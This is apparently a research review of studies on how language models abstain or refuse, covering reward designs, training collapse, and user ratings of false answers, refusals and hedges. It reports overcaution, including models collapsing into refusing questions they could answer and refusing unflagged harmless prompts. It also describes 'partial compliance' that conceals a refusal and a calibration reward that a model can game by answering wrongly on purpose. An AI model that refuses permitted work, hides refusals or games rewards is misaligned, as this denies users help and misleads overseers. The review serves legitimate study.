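Abstention recall is the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains. Abstention precision is the share of its abstentions that are correct. A model that always abstains has perfect recall but poor precision, while one that abstains only once, correctly, has perfect precision but almost no recall. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, is high only if both are high.

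Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, used these measures to test a refinement of TruthRL. Their method adjusts the incentive to abstain by $1 - 2\hat{p}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of correct answers among the sampled responses that attempt one. Abstaining gets a bonus of 0.67 if one of six attempts is right, and a penalty of 0.67 if five of six are right. They apply the adjustment after GRPO has compared the rewards with their average. Otherwise, a bonus for abstaining would raise the average on hard questions and weaken the encouragement for the rare correct answers.

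The refinement made little difference. TIAR had a higher F1 score than TruthRL on 17 of 31 test sets, and each result comes from a single training run. The abstract reports that TIAR had the best F1 score in five of six categories, but in the detailed results it leads outright in only one category when built on Llama and two when built on Qwen3.

Pan and colleagues' comparison with larger commercial models is more informative. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

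| Model | Answers that change over time | Maths with missing information | False premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77%, 73% | 100%, 62% | 83%, 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77%, 36% | 100%, 68% | 74%, 59% |
| Gemini 3 | 100%, 20% | 100%, 62% | 88%, 67% |
| TIAR (8 billion parameters) | 66%, 71% | 100%, 57% | 90%, 52% |

On the maths problems, none of the four models abstained on a problem it should have answered, but each answered about a third or more of the unsolvable ones. Gemini 3 abstained on only a fifth of the questions where it had no way to check that its answer was up to date. An 8-billion-parameter model with targeted training came fairly close to much larger ones, although it could answer far fewer questions correctly. Neither set of results shows how well the best current models abstain, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, and the training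 experiments described here use open models of 8 billion parameters or fewer.

### Would the withheld answers have been right?

A lower error rate doesn't prove that a model abstains well, because withholding answers at random also reduces errors. To find out whether the abstentions were justified, researchers need to know what the model would otherwise have said.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, changed the prompt rather than training the models, and asked for a best guess after every abstention. Their prompt announced a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for an error and 0.4 for abstaining, asked for a confidence estimate, and listed principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of a set of obscure factual questions, and 36% of its answers were wrong. With a plain prompt, it answered 97% and got 53% wrong. Judging by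 the forced guesses, the I-CALM prompt led it to withhold 64% of its would-be errors, but also 19% of its would-be correct answers. When told simply to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it withheld 88% of the errors and more than half of the correct answers. The simpler instruction would look better if judged only by the error rate among answers, which fell to 22%.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, applied similar reasoning to TruthRL. On average, the starting model had been wrong on 84% of the questions that the TruthRL version declined to answer, so about one abstention in six replaced a correct answer. They then took the starting model without further training and withheld its least certain answers until it answered as many questions as the TruthRL version. They measured uncertainty by sampling several answers to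 each question and checking how much their meanings differed. This method was just as good at choosing what to withhold, with 85% of the withheld answers wrong.

TruthRL still made fewer errors at the same answer rate, 27% against 31%, because its training had also improved its answers. Zhang and colleagues trained a model only for accuracy and used a separate confidence test to decide which answers to withhold. It made slightly fewer errors than TruthRL, at 26%, and they could change how cautious it was without retraining. TruthRL's caution was much harder to adjust. Changing the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0.5 moved its answer rate by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings, although Wei and colleagues had found a larger effect on CRAG, where the same change raised abstention from 15% to 34%.

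### Refusing everything, or never refusing

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) shows how sensitive a small model can be to the reward. The researchers trained two models on four-option medical exam questions with "I don't know" as an extra choice. Correct answers earned 1 and wrong answers earned −1. Each cell in the last two columns gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

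| Reward for abstaining | Threshold for answering | Granite, 2 billion parameters | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49, 51, 0 | 61, 39, 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46, 46, 7 | 60, 33, 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15, 6, 78 | 56, 27, 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0, 0, 100 | 48, 10, 41 |

The first row matches the formula's prediction. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so at a reward of −0.5 abstaining never beats guessing, and neither model abstained. The bottom row does not match the prediction for Granite, which should have kept answering the questions it was sure of. Qwen3's result at 0.3 is less impressive than the fall in errors suggests, because it lost as many correct answers as errors. Before training, with the extra option available, it got 65% right and 27% wrong. The test had only about 100 questions, so most of these percentages have a margin of error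 of up to 10 points. Jha and colleagues' measure of "abstention recall" would not reveal Granite's failure, since it counts every abstention as justified and gives a model that refuses everything a score of 100%.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* how such a collapse can happen. Suppose $L = 3$, and the model is right 95% of the time on half its training questions and 10% of the time on the rest. Answering earns 0.8 on average on the easy half and −2.6 on the hard half. The best policy answers only the easy half and averages 0.4. But a model that answers everything averages −0.9, so becoming less willing to answer any question, easy or hard, also raises its score. If its willingness to answer easy and hard questions is linked, training on the hard half also stops it from answering the easy half.

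Che and colleagues prove that the KL penalty can't be relied on to stop this by pulling the model back towards its earlier behaviour. If the model answers with probability $s$, both the push from the reward and the pull from the penalty are proportional to $s(1-s)$. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. The pull therefore fades as the model stops answering, which is when it is needed.

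They reproduced the collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using 500 questions that it could answer reliably. Within ten training steps, the median probability that it would answer fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run that ignored the rewards on hard questions, the probability stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps. During a collapse the average reward rises towards zero, so a developer watching the reward would see steady improvement.

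Che and colleagues chose training questions on which always answering loses points, and made the model choose between answering and refusing with its first token. TruthRL probably avoided learning to refuse everything because its starting model, when given retrieved documents, was right slightly more often than wrong, so answering everything did not lose points overall.

The opposite failure occurs when a model never tries abstaining. On open-ended maths problems, Jha and colleagues' Granite model abstained 0.03% of the time before training and not at all afterwards. After supervised fine-tuning on data in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know", followed by reinforcement learning, it abstained on 39% of the problems. Errors fell from 54% to 26%, and correct answers fell from 46% to 35%.

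Che and colleagues avoid both failures by making the model answer every question and state its confidence. The developer then withholds answers whose confidence is below a chosen threshold. In their 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of questions answered from 47% to about 80% and raised accuracy from 43% to 69%.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that the reward for stated confidence also needs care. Suppose the only reward is a penalty equal to the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with a 30% chance of being right loses 0.21 on average if it honestly states 30%, but loses nothing if it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0%. Adding 1 point for each correct answer removes this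 incentive, because an honest model with a chance $p$ of being right then earns $p^2$ on average, which rises with $p$.

### What an answer key leaves open

Researchers with an answer key can find errors that raters would miss and count the correct answers a model withholds. A panel that saw only the collapsed model's refusals could have found them honest and appropriately modest, with no way to know that the model could have answered 95% of the questions.

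But an answer key doesn't show how bad an error is compared with an abstention. Under TruthRL's reward, one wrong answer cancels out one right answer. That might suit a film quiz, but not questions about drug doses. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty might reflect the likely harm, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users. Researchers therefore choose $L$ themselves, and rarely ask users how many unanswered questions they would accept to avoid one false answer. If users dislike abstentions enough, they may switch to a model that guesses.

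We also learn little from the answer key about how people would receive these refusals. In several of the experiments the model had to abstain with a fixed phrase, usually "I don't know". Abstain-R1 gave explanations, but only another language model judged them. Language-model judges also make mistakes. Pan and colleagues' judge agreed with human annotators 82.3% of the time in an earlier check, so differences of a point or two between methods mean little. Wei and colleagues' main result is more reliable, since three different judges put TruthRL's error rate on CRAG between 18% and 20%.

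## An experiment comparing correct answers, false answers and refusals

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether people would rather have a guess than a refusal. They asked 599 people to rate 18 responses each from what looked like a single AI system. People were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than correct ones. The researchers did not train a model on these ratings, so the experiment doesn't test RLHF, but it does show how people rate refusals when they can't see what the system would otherwise have told them.

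### Making and checking the false answers

Nahar and colleagues took their questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions that OpenAI also used for InstructGPT. They skipped polarising and obscure topics, which left everyday questions such as whether spicy food can cause ulcers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the responses in October 2025. For each correct response, the researchers gave the model the benchmark's own answer and asked for two short sentences. For the false response, they told it to change some important information in the correct one while keeping the result believable. For the question of whether American lawyers can lie on a client's behalf, the correct response is that they can't, and the false one is that they can sometimes bend the truth to protect the client.

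Nahar and colleagues compared every false answer with the benchmark's answer by hand. Two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3, then independently judged whether the correct answer would have to be true if the false one were. The researchers kept a question only if both models answered no. A true but irrelevant sentence would also pass the models' test, so the comparison by hand is the more important check. The researchers used the first 36 questions that passed both checks.

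Each participant saw 18 of these questions with one response to each. The responses appeared on the screen as if the system were typing them. There were five groups of about 120 people. One group saw nine correct answers, nine false ones and no refusals. Two groups saw eight correct answers, eight false ones and two refusals, and the other two saw seven correct answers, seven false ones and four refusals. In each pair of groups with the same number of refusals, one group saw only "I am unable to answer that question" or a near-identical sentence. The other group also saw a reason, which was either that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

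After each response, participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. If the response was an answer, they also rated its accuracy from 1 to 5. The researchers had told participants that the study was about judging accuracy, and revealed only at the end that the researchers had deliberately included false answers.

Two features of this design affect how far the results apply to real chatbots. Exactly half of the answers in every group were false, and every refusal was a false refusal because each question had a known answer.

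### Less accurate than the truth, but more satisfying than a refusal

The table gives the average ratings for each group.

| Group | Satisfaction: correct | Satisfaction: false | Satisfaction: refusal | Rated accuracy: correct | Rated accuracy: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | – | 3.98 | 3.06 |
| Two refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | 3.86 | 3.06 |
| Two refusals, with reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | 3.89 | 3.05 |
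| Four refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 | 3.92 | 3.11 |
| Four refusals, with reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 | 3.91 | 3.16 |

Satisfaction was about 0.8 points lower for a false answer than for a correct one, and about 1.8 points lower for a refusal without a reason than for a false answer. Refusals without a reason averaged 1.23 on a scale that starts at 1, so at least three-quarters of their ratings were the lowest possible.

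Nahar and colleagues conclude that satisfaction and perceived accuracy are distinct judgments. People could tell correct answers from false ones to some extent, so failing to notice any difference does not fully explain the higher satisfaction with false answers. However, they rated the false answers at about 3.1 for accuracy, slightly above the middle of the scale. Many participants must have found them at least partly believable, and people who believe an answer would naturally prefer it to none. It would be more troubling if people preferred answers they knew to be wrong. Testing this would require satisfaction ratings for only the false answers that participants had marked as inaccurate, which Nahar and colleagues do not report.

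The participants seem to have favoured refusals in principle. At the end of the session, they agreed, with an average score of 4.12 out of 5, that it is more ethical for an AI system to refuse than to risk giving false information. They were neutral, at 3.03, about whether they would rather get some answer than none. Their low ratings of actual refusals may partly reflect the questions asked. A system may look honest if it declines to guess the date of an obscure bridge, but it looks incompetent if it cannot say whether tap water is safe to drink.

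### Why a reason helped only when refusals were rare

Adding a reason raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 when people saw two refusals. When they saw four, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant (p = .111). The difference between the two effects was significant, so the reason probably helped more when people saw fewer refusals.

Nahar and colleagues take this to mean that explanations cannot make up for refusing too often. The cause may instead be repetition. The refusals gave only two reasons, in nearly fixed wording, so participants with two refusals saw each reason once and those with four saw each one twice. A reason that looks thoughtful at first can look like a stock phrase when repeated. To separate the effect of repeated reasons from that of the number of refusals, researchers would have to vary the wording or give reasons specific to each question,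 as RUL was trained to do.

People gave refusals without a reason almost the same rating whether there were two or four. The ratings with two refusals were already so low that they had little room to fall, so this does not prove that people are indifferent to how often a system refuses.

The reasons were also untrue, because the researchers assigned them by rotation and the system had not failed to find any information. A false reason therefore made a false refusal more satisfying, which was the risk with RUL's polite explanations. Citations carry a similar risk. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which they increased trust even when they gave weak support.

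Even explained refusals, at 1.91, scored far below RUL's 4.6. The scores are not directly comparable, because RUL's panel had a rubric for good refusals, while Nahar and colleagues asked people how satisfied they were with "the AI's answer", and a refusal contains no answer.

Refusals also lowered satisfaction with the session as a whole. Average satisfaction over all 18 responses was 3.38 without refusals and 3.21 with two explained ones, a barely significant difference (p = .049). Based on the group averages in the table, it was about 3.13 with two unexplained refusals, 2.98 with four explained ones and 2.91 with four unexplained ones.

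### Do refusals make the other answers more credible?

Nahar and colleagues found no sign that refusing some questions makes an AI's other answers more believable by making it seem more careful. Groups that saw refusals did not rate the accuracy of correct or false answers significantly differently from groups that didn't. Participants also guessed how confident the AI was in each response. They thought it was much less confident when it refused, but no more confident in its other answers.

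Nahar and colleagues suggest that users do not automatically recognise caution as discernment, but the refusals in this experiment showed no discernment. They replaced equal numbers of correct and false answers, so half of the remaining answers were false however often the system refused. Participants would have been mistaken to give the refusing systems extra credit.

A well-trained model should instead refuse mainly when its answer would have been false. TruthRL's abstentions, for example, mostly replaced errors, which made its remaining answers more reliable. To test whether people notice such an improvement, researchers would have to replace mainly false answers with refusals, and probably let people learn over time which answers were right.

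### Unpopular refusals, unchanged overall ratings

After the last response, participants rated the system as a whole. These ratings did not differ significantly between the five groups (p = .698). The system without refusals scored 0.09 points higher than the average of the others (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.28), so a large difference is unlikely.

Ratings varied with participants' need for cognitive closure, which is a desire for definite answers and a dislike of uncertainty. Participants had completed a short questionnaire measuring this before the session. Those one standard deviation above the mean rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the refusing systems (p = .003). Those one standard deviation below the mean rated it 0.24 points lower, though this difference could be due to chance (p = .087).

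People with a high need for closure were also worse at telling true from false. They rated correct answers 0.72 points more accurate than false ones, compared with 0.93 points for people with a low need. So the users most likely to prefer a system that always answers may also be the ones it misleads most easily. Participants rated individual refusals much lower than answers, and those with a high need for closure were not noticeably harsher.

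### One score for trust, liking and usefulness

The overall evaluation measures much more than trust. It averages 13 items: three adjectives each for warmth, competence, trust and usefulness, plus a statement about intending to use the system again. Nahar and colleagues combined the items after a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying variables that could explain why ratings rise and fall together. All 13 items loaded strongly on a single factor, which means roughly that each item was strongly correlated with that factor.

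| Adjective | Loading | Implied correlation with "trustworthy" |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 0.80 | – |
| Reliable | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Likable | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Useful | 0.89 | 0.71 |

The last column multiplies each item's loading by the loading of "trustworthy". The result is the correlation between the two items if the factor explains all of their relationship. On that assumption, ratings of "trustworthy" correlated more strongly with ratings of "useful" than with ratings of "reliable". From the combined score alone, a researcher cannot tell whether a participant trusted the system, liked it or found it useful.

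Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how consistently a set of items varies together, was .96. For $k$ standardised items with an average correlation of $\bar r$,

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r}$$

With 13 items, an alpha of .96 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.65 between items. A high alpha doesn't show that a scale measures what its name suggests, though researchers often cite it as a sign of a good scale. Alpha also rises with the number of items, so an average correlation of only 0.4 between 13 items would still give an alpha of .90.

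The single factor describes differences between people, and someone who is enthusiastic about AI may rate every item highly, so it doesn't prove that trust and liking are the same thing. Refusals could still make a system seem more trustworthy and less useful, and the two changes would then cancel out in the combined score. Nahar and colleagues give the average for each adjective only across all participants. They have published their data, so others could compare ratings of "trustworthy" between the groups, although a single adjective is a crude measure of trust.

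Better scales can separate some of these attitudes. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the most widely used questionnaire on trust in AI, which Nahar and colleagues cite as a source for their trust items. Its developers treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, but Scharowski and colleagues found in an experiment with 1,485 people that the two were better measured separately. Nahar and colleagues' evaluation uses only favourable adjectives, so it might miss a refusal's effect if the refusal reduced distrust without making people view the system more favourably.

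*Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) describes a scale that separates emotional trust, trust in competence, belief in the system's good intentions and integrity, and perceived risk. Emotional trust correlated at only 0.56 with trust in competence, so people can feel one without the other. But in *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.966, so the researchers merged them, while competence remained distinct.

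### Would these ratings train a model to guess?

Nahar and colleagues warn that feedback like this could teach a model to guess. In their example, a user asks for the capital of Pennsylvania in 1850. One response is "State College", which is wrong, and the other is that the system isn't confident enough to answer. A user may suspect that "State College" is wrong and still prefer it because it is concrete. If RLHF rewards that preference, the model learns to guess instead of abstaining.

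The satisfaction ratings show how strong this incentive could be. Suppose a developer used the averages for the group with two unexplained refusals as rewards, rescaled so that a refusal earns 0 and a correct answer earns 1. A false answer would then earn

$$\frac{2.98 - 1.23}{3.75 - 1.23} \approx 0.69$$

Right-or-wrong grading gives a false answer 0, and TruthRL gives it −1. A reward of 0.69 would make guessing better than refusing even if the model were certain to be wrong. Using the ratings for two refusals that included explanations, a false answer would get 0.58, so explaining refusals would weaken the incentive to guess but not remove it.

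Developers, however, usually train reward models on paired comparisons, and no participant in this experiment saw both a false answer and a refusal to the same question. Seeing them side by side could change a rater's judgment in either direction. The rater might infer from the refusal that the question is difficult, or might find the refusal even less useful next to a fluent answer.

Annotators may also have instructions to put truthfulness first, and they may have reference answers or time to look things up. The participants knew they were judging accuracy but had no rubric for deciding how satisfying a refusal should be. They hadn't chosen the questions, had nothing to lose from a wrong answer and couldn't ask a follow-up. The responses were also written in advance, and a model given the correct answer had deliberately made the false ones believable. Hallucinations in ordinary use may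 be easier or harder to spot than these.

Even with these limits, the warning is plausible. Bai and colleagues' reward model was trained on real comparisons and still scored a confident error higher than an admission of ignorance, though SALU's training shows that a penalty for made-up answers can counter this incentive. Nahar and colleagues recommend measuring whether answers are correct, whether refusals are appropriate and what users think of both. They don't recommend that developers relax their refusal policies to please users.

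### Withheld suggestions in an earlier experiment

Ratings of a whole system can also miss large differences in how much it helps people. In *Know What Not To Know*, Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023) asked 108 people to decide whether short phrases described a laptop or a jacket, with label suggestions from a fictional program. Its suggestions for the 20 clear phrases were always correct. For the 10 ambiguous ones, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand", one group saw correct suggestions, one saw wrong suggestions and one saw none. Participants rated their trust in the program and its competence on a seven-point scale.

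| Suggestions for ambiguous phrases | Users' accuracy on those phrases | Rated trustworthiness | Rated competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 76% | 5.78 | 5.75 |
| None | 69% | 5.72 | 5.58 |
| Wrong | 42% | 5.88 | 5.75 |

The ratings did not differ significantly, although wrong suggestions made people much less accurate. With about 36 people in each group, the study could have missed a difference of up to roughly half a point in trust. Still, there was no evidence that users noticed which program had misled them. Just over half of those who saw wrong suggestions said they had not been influenced by them.

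Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that abstaining need not damage a system's credibility, and Nahar and colleagues' overall ratings are consistent with this. Both results are encouraging for developers who worry that users will reject a cautious system. However, the misleading program scored as well as the accurate one, so such ratings may be a poor way to find out which system deserves trust.

### Hedged answers and what people do with them

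Instead of refusing, a system can give an answer and admit that it is unsure. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested such hedges with 404 people, who each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most could see a fictional search engine's answers, adapted from real responses by Microsoft's Copilot. Half of these answers were wrong. In two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or in an impersonal form ("It's unclear, but…"). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other.

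| Measure | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Belief that the system is trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
| Intention to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and made people more accurate. Impersonal hedges had smaller, non-significant effects on both. People who saw no AI answers did best. Nearly all of them searched the internet, compared with about a fifth of those who saw AI answers without hedges.

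The hedges helped largely because the system was often wrong. In the group shown first-person hedges, Kim and colleagues found that a hedge raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. On these exploratory figures, hedging at random would do more harm than good if the system were right more than about 74% of the time. For hedges to help, a system more accurate than that would have to hedge mainly when it was likely to be wrong.

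In all three experiments, people's general opinion of a system's trustworthiness or quality barely changed when it admitted its limits. Reactions to individual responses did change in the experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Nahar and colleagues, where people were less confident in hedged answers and much less satisfied with refusals.

The choice of scale can affect whether a study detects a change in people's intention to use a system. Kim and colleagues measured this intention separately and found that first-person hedges lowered it by 0.34 points, while beliefs about trustworthiness hardly changed. In Nahar and colleagues' evaluation, intention to use is one of 13 items, so the same fall would lower the combined score by less than 0.03 points.

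Other ways of showing uncertainty can backfire. In an experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking the uncertainty of individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often. Marking uncertain relations between parts of the answer led people to check fewer outside sources, apparently because they treated the display as a substitute.

Withholding an answer can also change the mistakes people make. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment with clinicians whose AI system withheld some of its predictions. Withholding them partly offset the harm that inaccurate predictions did to the clinicians' treatment decisions. But clinicians who knew the system had abstained made significantly more false negative errors, missing something they should have marked, perhaps because they took the abstention as a sign that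 there was nothing to find.

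## How users react to safety refusals in ratings, votes and chat logs

A safety refusal can annoy a user in a way that an abstention doesn't, because the model seems able to answer but unwilling, and its refusal may imply that the user has bad intentions. Researchers have studied reactions to safety refusals in experiments where people rate responses, in votes on a public website, and in chat logs that show whether users continued after a refusal. People tended to react badly in all three. It is less clear how much their reaction depended on whether the refusal was justified, and none of the research measured trust directly.

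### Ratings of five ways to respond

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four styles of refusal in two studies, one on requests beyond a model's technical abilities and one on requests that its policies restrict. Participants found brief, unexplained refusals more frustrating and less useful, and generally liked refusals that steered them towards something else.

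Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, varied the user's motive as well as the response. Their 480 American participants each put eight ready-made questions to a chatbot, which produced 3,840 sets of ratings. With each question came a motive to imagine. Someone asking how to make fire without matches, for example, was either preparing for a camping trip or planning a crime and wanting to burn the evidence. GPT-4o had written five responses to every question in advance:

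- a full answer;
- a direct refusal, with no reason;
- an explained refusal;
- a redirection, which declines but offers related, safer information;
- partial compliance, which gives general information without details the user could act on, and never mentions that anything is missing.

For half the participants, the chatbot answered the questions with harmless motives and refused those with malicious ones. For the other half, it did the reverse. Everyone saw each of the four kinds of refusal once and rated every response on seven-point scales. Zheng and colleagues count partial compliance as a refusal. The table shows how far the average ratings for refusals differed from those for full answers.

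| Response | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency | Willingness to use again | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compliance | −1.41 | −0.62 | −0.94 | −1.21 | +1.11 |
| Explained refusal | −2.68 | −1.45 | −1.10 | −2.19 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | −2.74 | −1.71 | −1.77 | −2.25 | +2.27 |
| Direct refusal | −3.45 | −2.36 | −2.63 | −2.98 | +2.85 |

Partial compliance had less than half the negative effect of a direct refusal on every measure in the table. Adding a reason to a refusal raised its transparency rating by 1.5 points but its satisfaction rating by only 0.8.

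The refusal participants liked best, partial compliance, hid the fact that it was a refusal. Zheng and colleagues define it as appearing cooperative while being "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", and they instructed GPT-4o not to state that it was refusing or limiting anything. Participants partly noticed, rating it 1.34 points less compliant than a full answer, compared with 4.18 points for a direct refusal. But they rated the chatbot about as transparent in deciding what to disclose when it partially complied as when it gave an explained refusal, which openly declines and says why.

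Hiding a refusal can hurt users with good motives. A teacher who asks for experiments with household chemicals and gets a vague paragraph may assume that the model can't provide more, and so not rephrase the question or look elsewhere. OpenAI's safe completions resemble partial compliance, but they could include a note about what was left out. Zheng and colleagues did not test partial compliance with an added sentence saying that some details were omitted. If people liked that version as much, developers could disclose omissions without making responses less popular.

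### How much the user's motive mattered

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the type of response matters far more to users than their own motive does. They measured this with eta squared, the share of variation in ratings that a factor accounts for. For ratings of ethical appropriateness, it was 0.219 for the type of response and 0.0004 for the motive. The second figure is surprisingly small, since participants were told in the question to take their stated motive into account.

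The contrast partly reflects how the analysis divides up the effects. If people think it more appropriate to refuse a malicious request than a harmless one, and less appropriate to help with it, these opinions can cancel out in the average rating for malicious motives, so that motive alone appears to have no effect. They would show up instead in another factor in the analysis, whether the response suited the motive. Its eta squared was 0.013, about 30 times the figure for motive alone but only a seventeenth of the figure for the type of response.

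Adding up the regression coefficients that Zheng and colleagues published gives the average for each combination of response and motive. The table shows these averages for ethical appropriateness, relative to a full answer to a harmless request.

| Response | Harmless motive | Malicious motive |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0 | −0.31 |
| Partial compliance | −0.66 | −0.87 |
| Explained refusal | −1.92 | −1.28 |
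| Redirection | −2.02 | −1.72 |
| Direct refusal | −3.05 | −1.97 |

Participants found a direct refusal about 1.1 points more appropriate, and were 0.66 points more satisfied with it, when the motive was malicious than when it was harmless. Zheng and colleagues report the opposite, that people with malicious motives react worse to refusals than people with harmless ones. They base this on individual coefficients, which have no meaning by themselves here. In this experiment, the response and the motive together determine whether the two match, so many different sets of coefficients fit the ratings equally well, and only the sums are the same in every set.

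Even so, participants considered a full answer to a malicious request more appropriate than any refusal. This is partly because all 20 questions look harmless. They include how vaccines work, why a balanced diet is beneficial, and which classic jokes have stood the test of time. The malicious version of the vaccine question comes from someone writing a speech that falsely claims vaccines don't work. Refusing to explain vaccines would hardly hinder that person, who could find the same facts in an encyclopedia, so a participant could reasonably think the chatbot should answer. People might judge very differently if the answer itself were dangerous. Participants were also only imagining their motives, and Zheng and colleagues could not confirm that they stayed in character.

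### Reward models that disagree with users

RLHF trains a model on a reward model's scores, so Zheng and colleagues also checked whether five publicly available reward models, and GPT-4o acting as a judge, ranked the five types of response the way participants had. They used their own questions and another 440 requests that look harmful but can be innocent in context.

The reward models' rankings often conflicted with the participants'. On both sets of requests, the reward models frequently scored partial compliance lowest of the four types of refusal. When the motive was malicious, several gave the top score to direct refusals, which participants liked least. Training a model on such scores would make its refusals less popular. Two reward models ranked full answers first on the harmful-looking requests whatever the motive, while others ranked them lower, so a developer's choice of reward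 model could change how often a model refuses and how it does so.

Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, found that language models serving as judges rewarded refusals more than human users did, a tendency Pasch calls moderation bias.

This mismatch shows that a high reward is poor evidence that users will like a refusal, but it is not necessarily a defect. Annotators may have been told to put harmlessness first, in which case a reward model that correctly predicts their choices will disagree with people who just want an answer. The low scores for partial compliance could also reflect its vagueness, which is a fault in an answer to a harmless question.

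Deployed models seldom use partial compliance. Zheng and colleagues found it less often than other kinds of refusal in nine models, the newest from 2025. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. The models complied fully in 17% of cases and partially in 4%. Most of their refusals were explicit and presented the request as morally wrong, though many offered or provided a safer alternative. The team counted a response as partial compliance only if it delivered a recognisable part of what the user had asked for. They may have classed a general overview as a refusal with an alternative, so the 4% may exclude many of the responses that Zheng and colleagues' participants liked.

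### Votes on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users type their own prompts, whereas people in an experiment rate answers to questions they didn't choose. Users see responses from two models and pick the better one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, leaving out longer conversations so that each vote concerned a single pair of responses.

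Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand and used them to train a classifier, which was 88% accurate on labelled responses left out of its training. The classifier sorted all the responses into five types. An ethical refusal cites safety, law or morality, even if it also mentions a technical limit, so it is roughly a safety refusal. A technical refusal cites missing information or abilities. This type includes abstentions, but also cases such as a chatbot that can't look up today's gold price without internet access. In a disclaimer, the model mentions an ethical or technical concern but still attempts the task.

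| Response | Number | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Ethical refusals won 8% of comparisons and tied in 41%, probably in many cases because both models had refused and the user had little reason to prefer either response. Pasch estimated that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21, after adjusting for which models were competing, the type of response the other model gave, and the length of both responses and their similarity to the prompt.

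Pasch suggests that people find ethical refusals patronising, while they accept technical ones as limits of the system. The other model's response may also affect how users judge a refusal. When a model declines to give today's gold price, the other model probably doesn't have it either, and its answer may be out of date or invented. But when a model declines on ethical grounds, the other response often shows the user what they are missing, which makes the refusal look unnecessary, however politely it is worded.

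The wording of refusals seemed to matter. Ethical refusals that were one standard deviation longer had a win rate 9 points higher, and those that were one standard deviation more similar to the prompt had a win rate 1.6 points higher. Length made no significant difference for technical refusals. Pasch didn't record whether refusals gave a reason or offered an alternative, so length is only a rough indicator of either.

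### Refusals of prompts that were not flagged

Many of the unpopular refusals were probably false refusals. Pasch ran the prompts that had led to ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content such as hate, violence and requests for help with crime. It flagged only 30% of them. The rest included requests for light-hearted jokes and ways to cheat in video games.

| Prompts that led to an ethical refusal | Number | Won | Lost | Tied |
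|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 1,859 | 7% | 55% | 38% |
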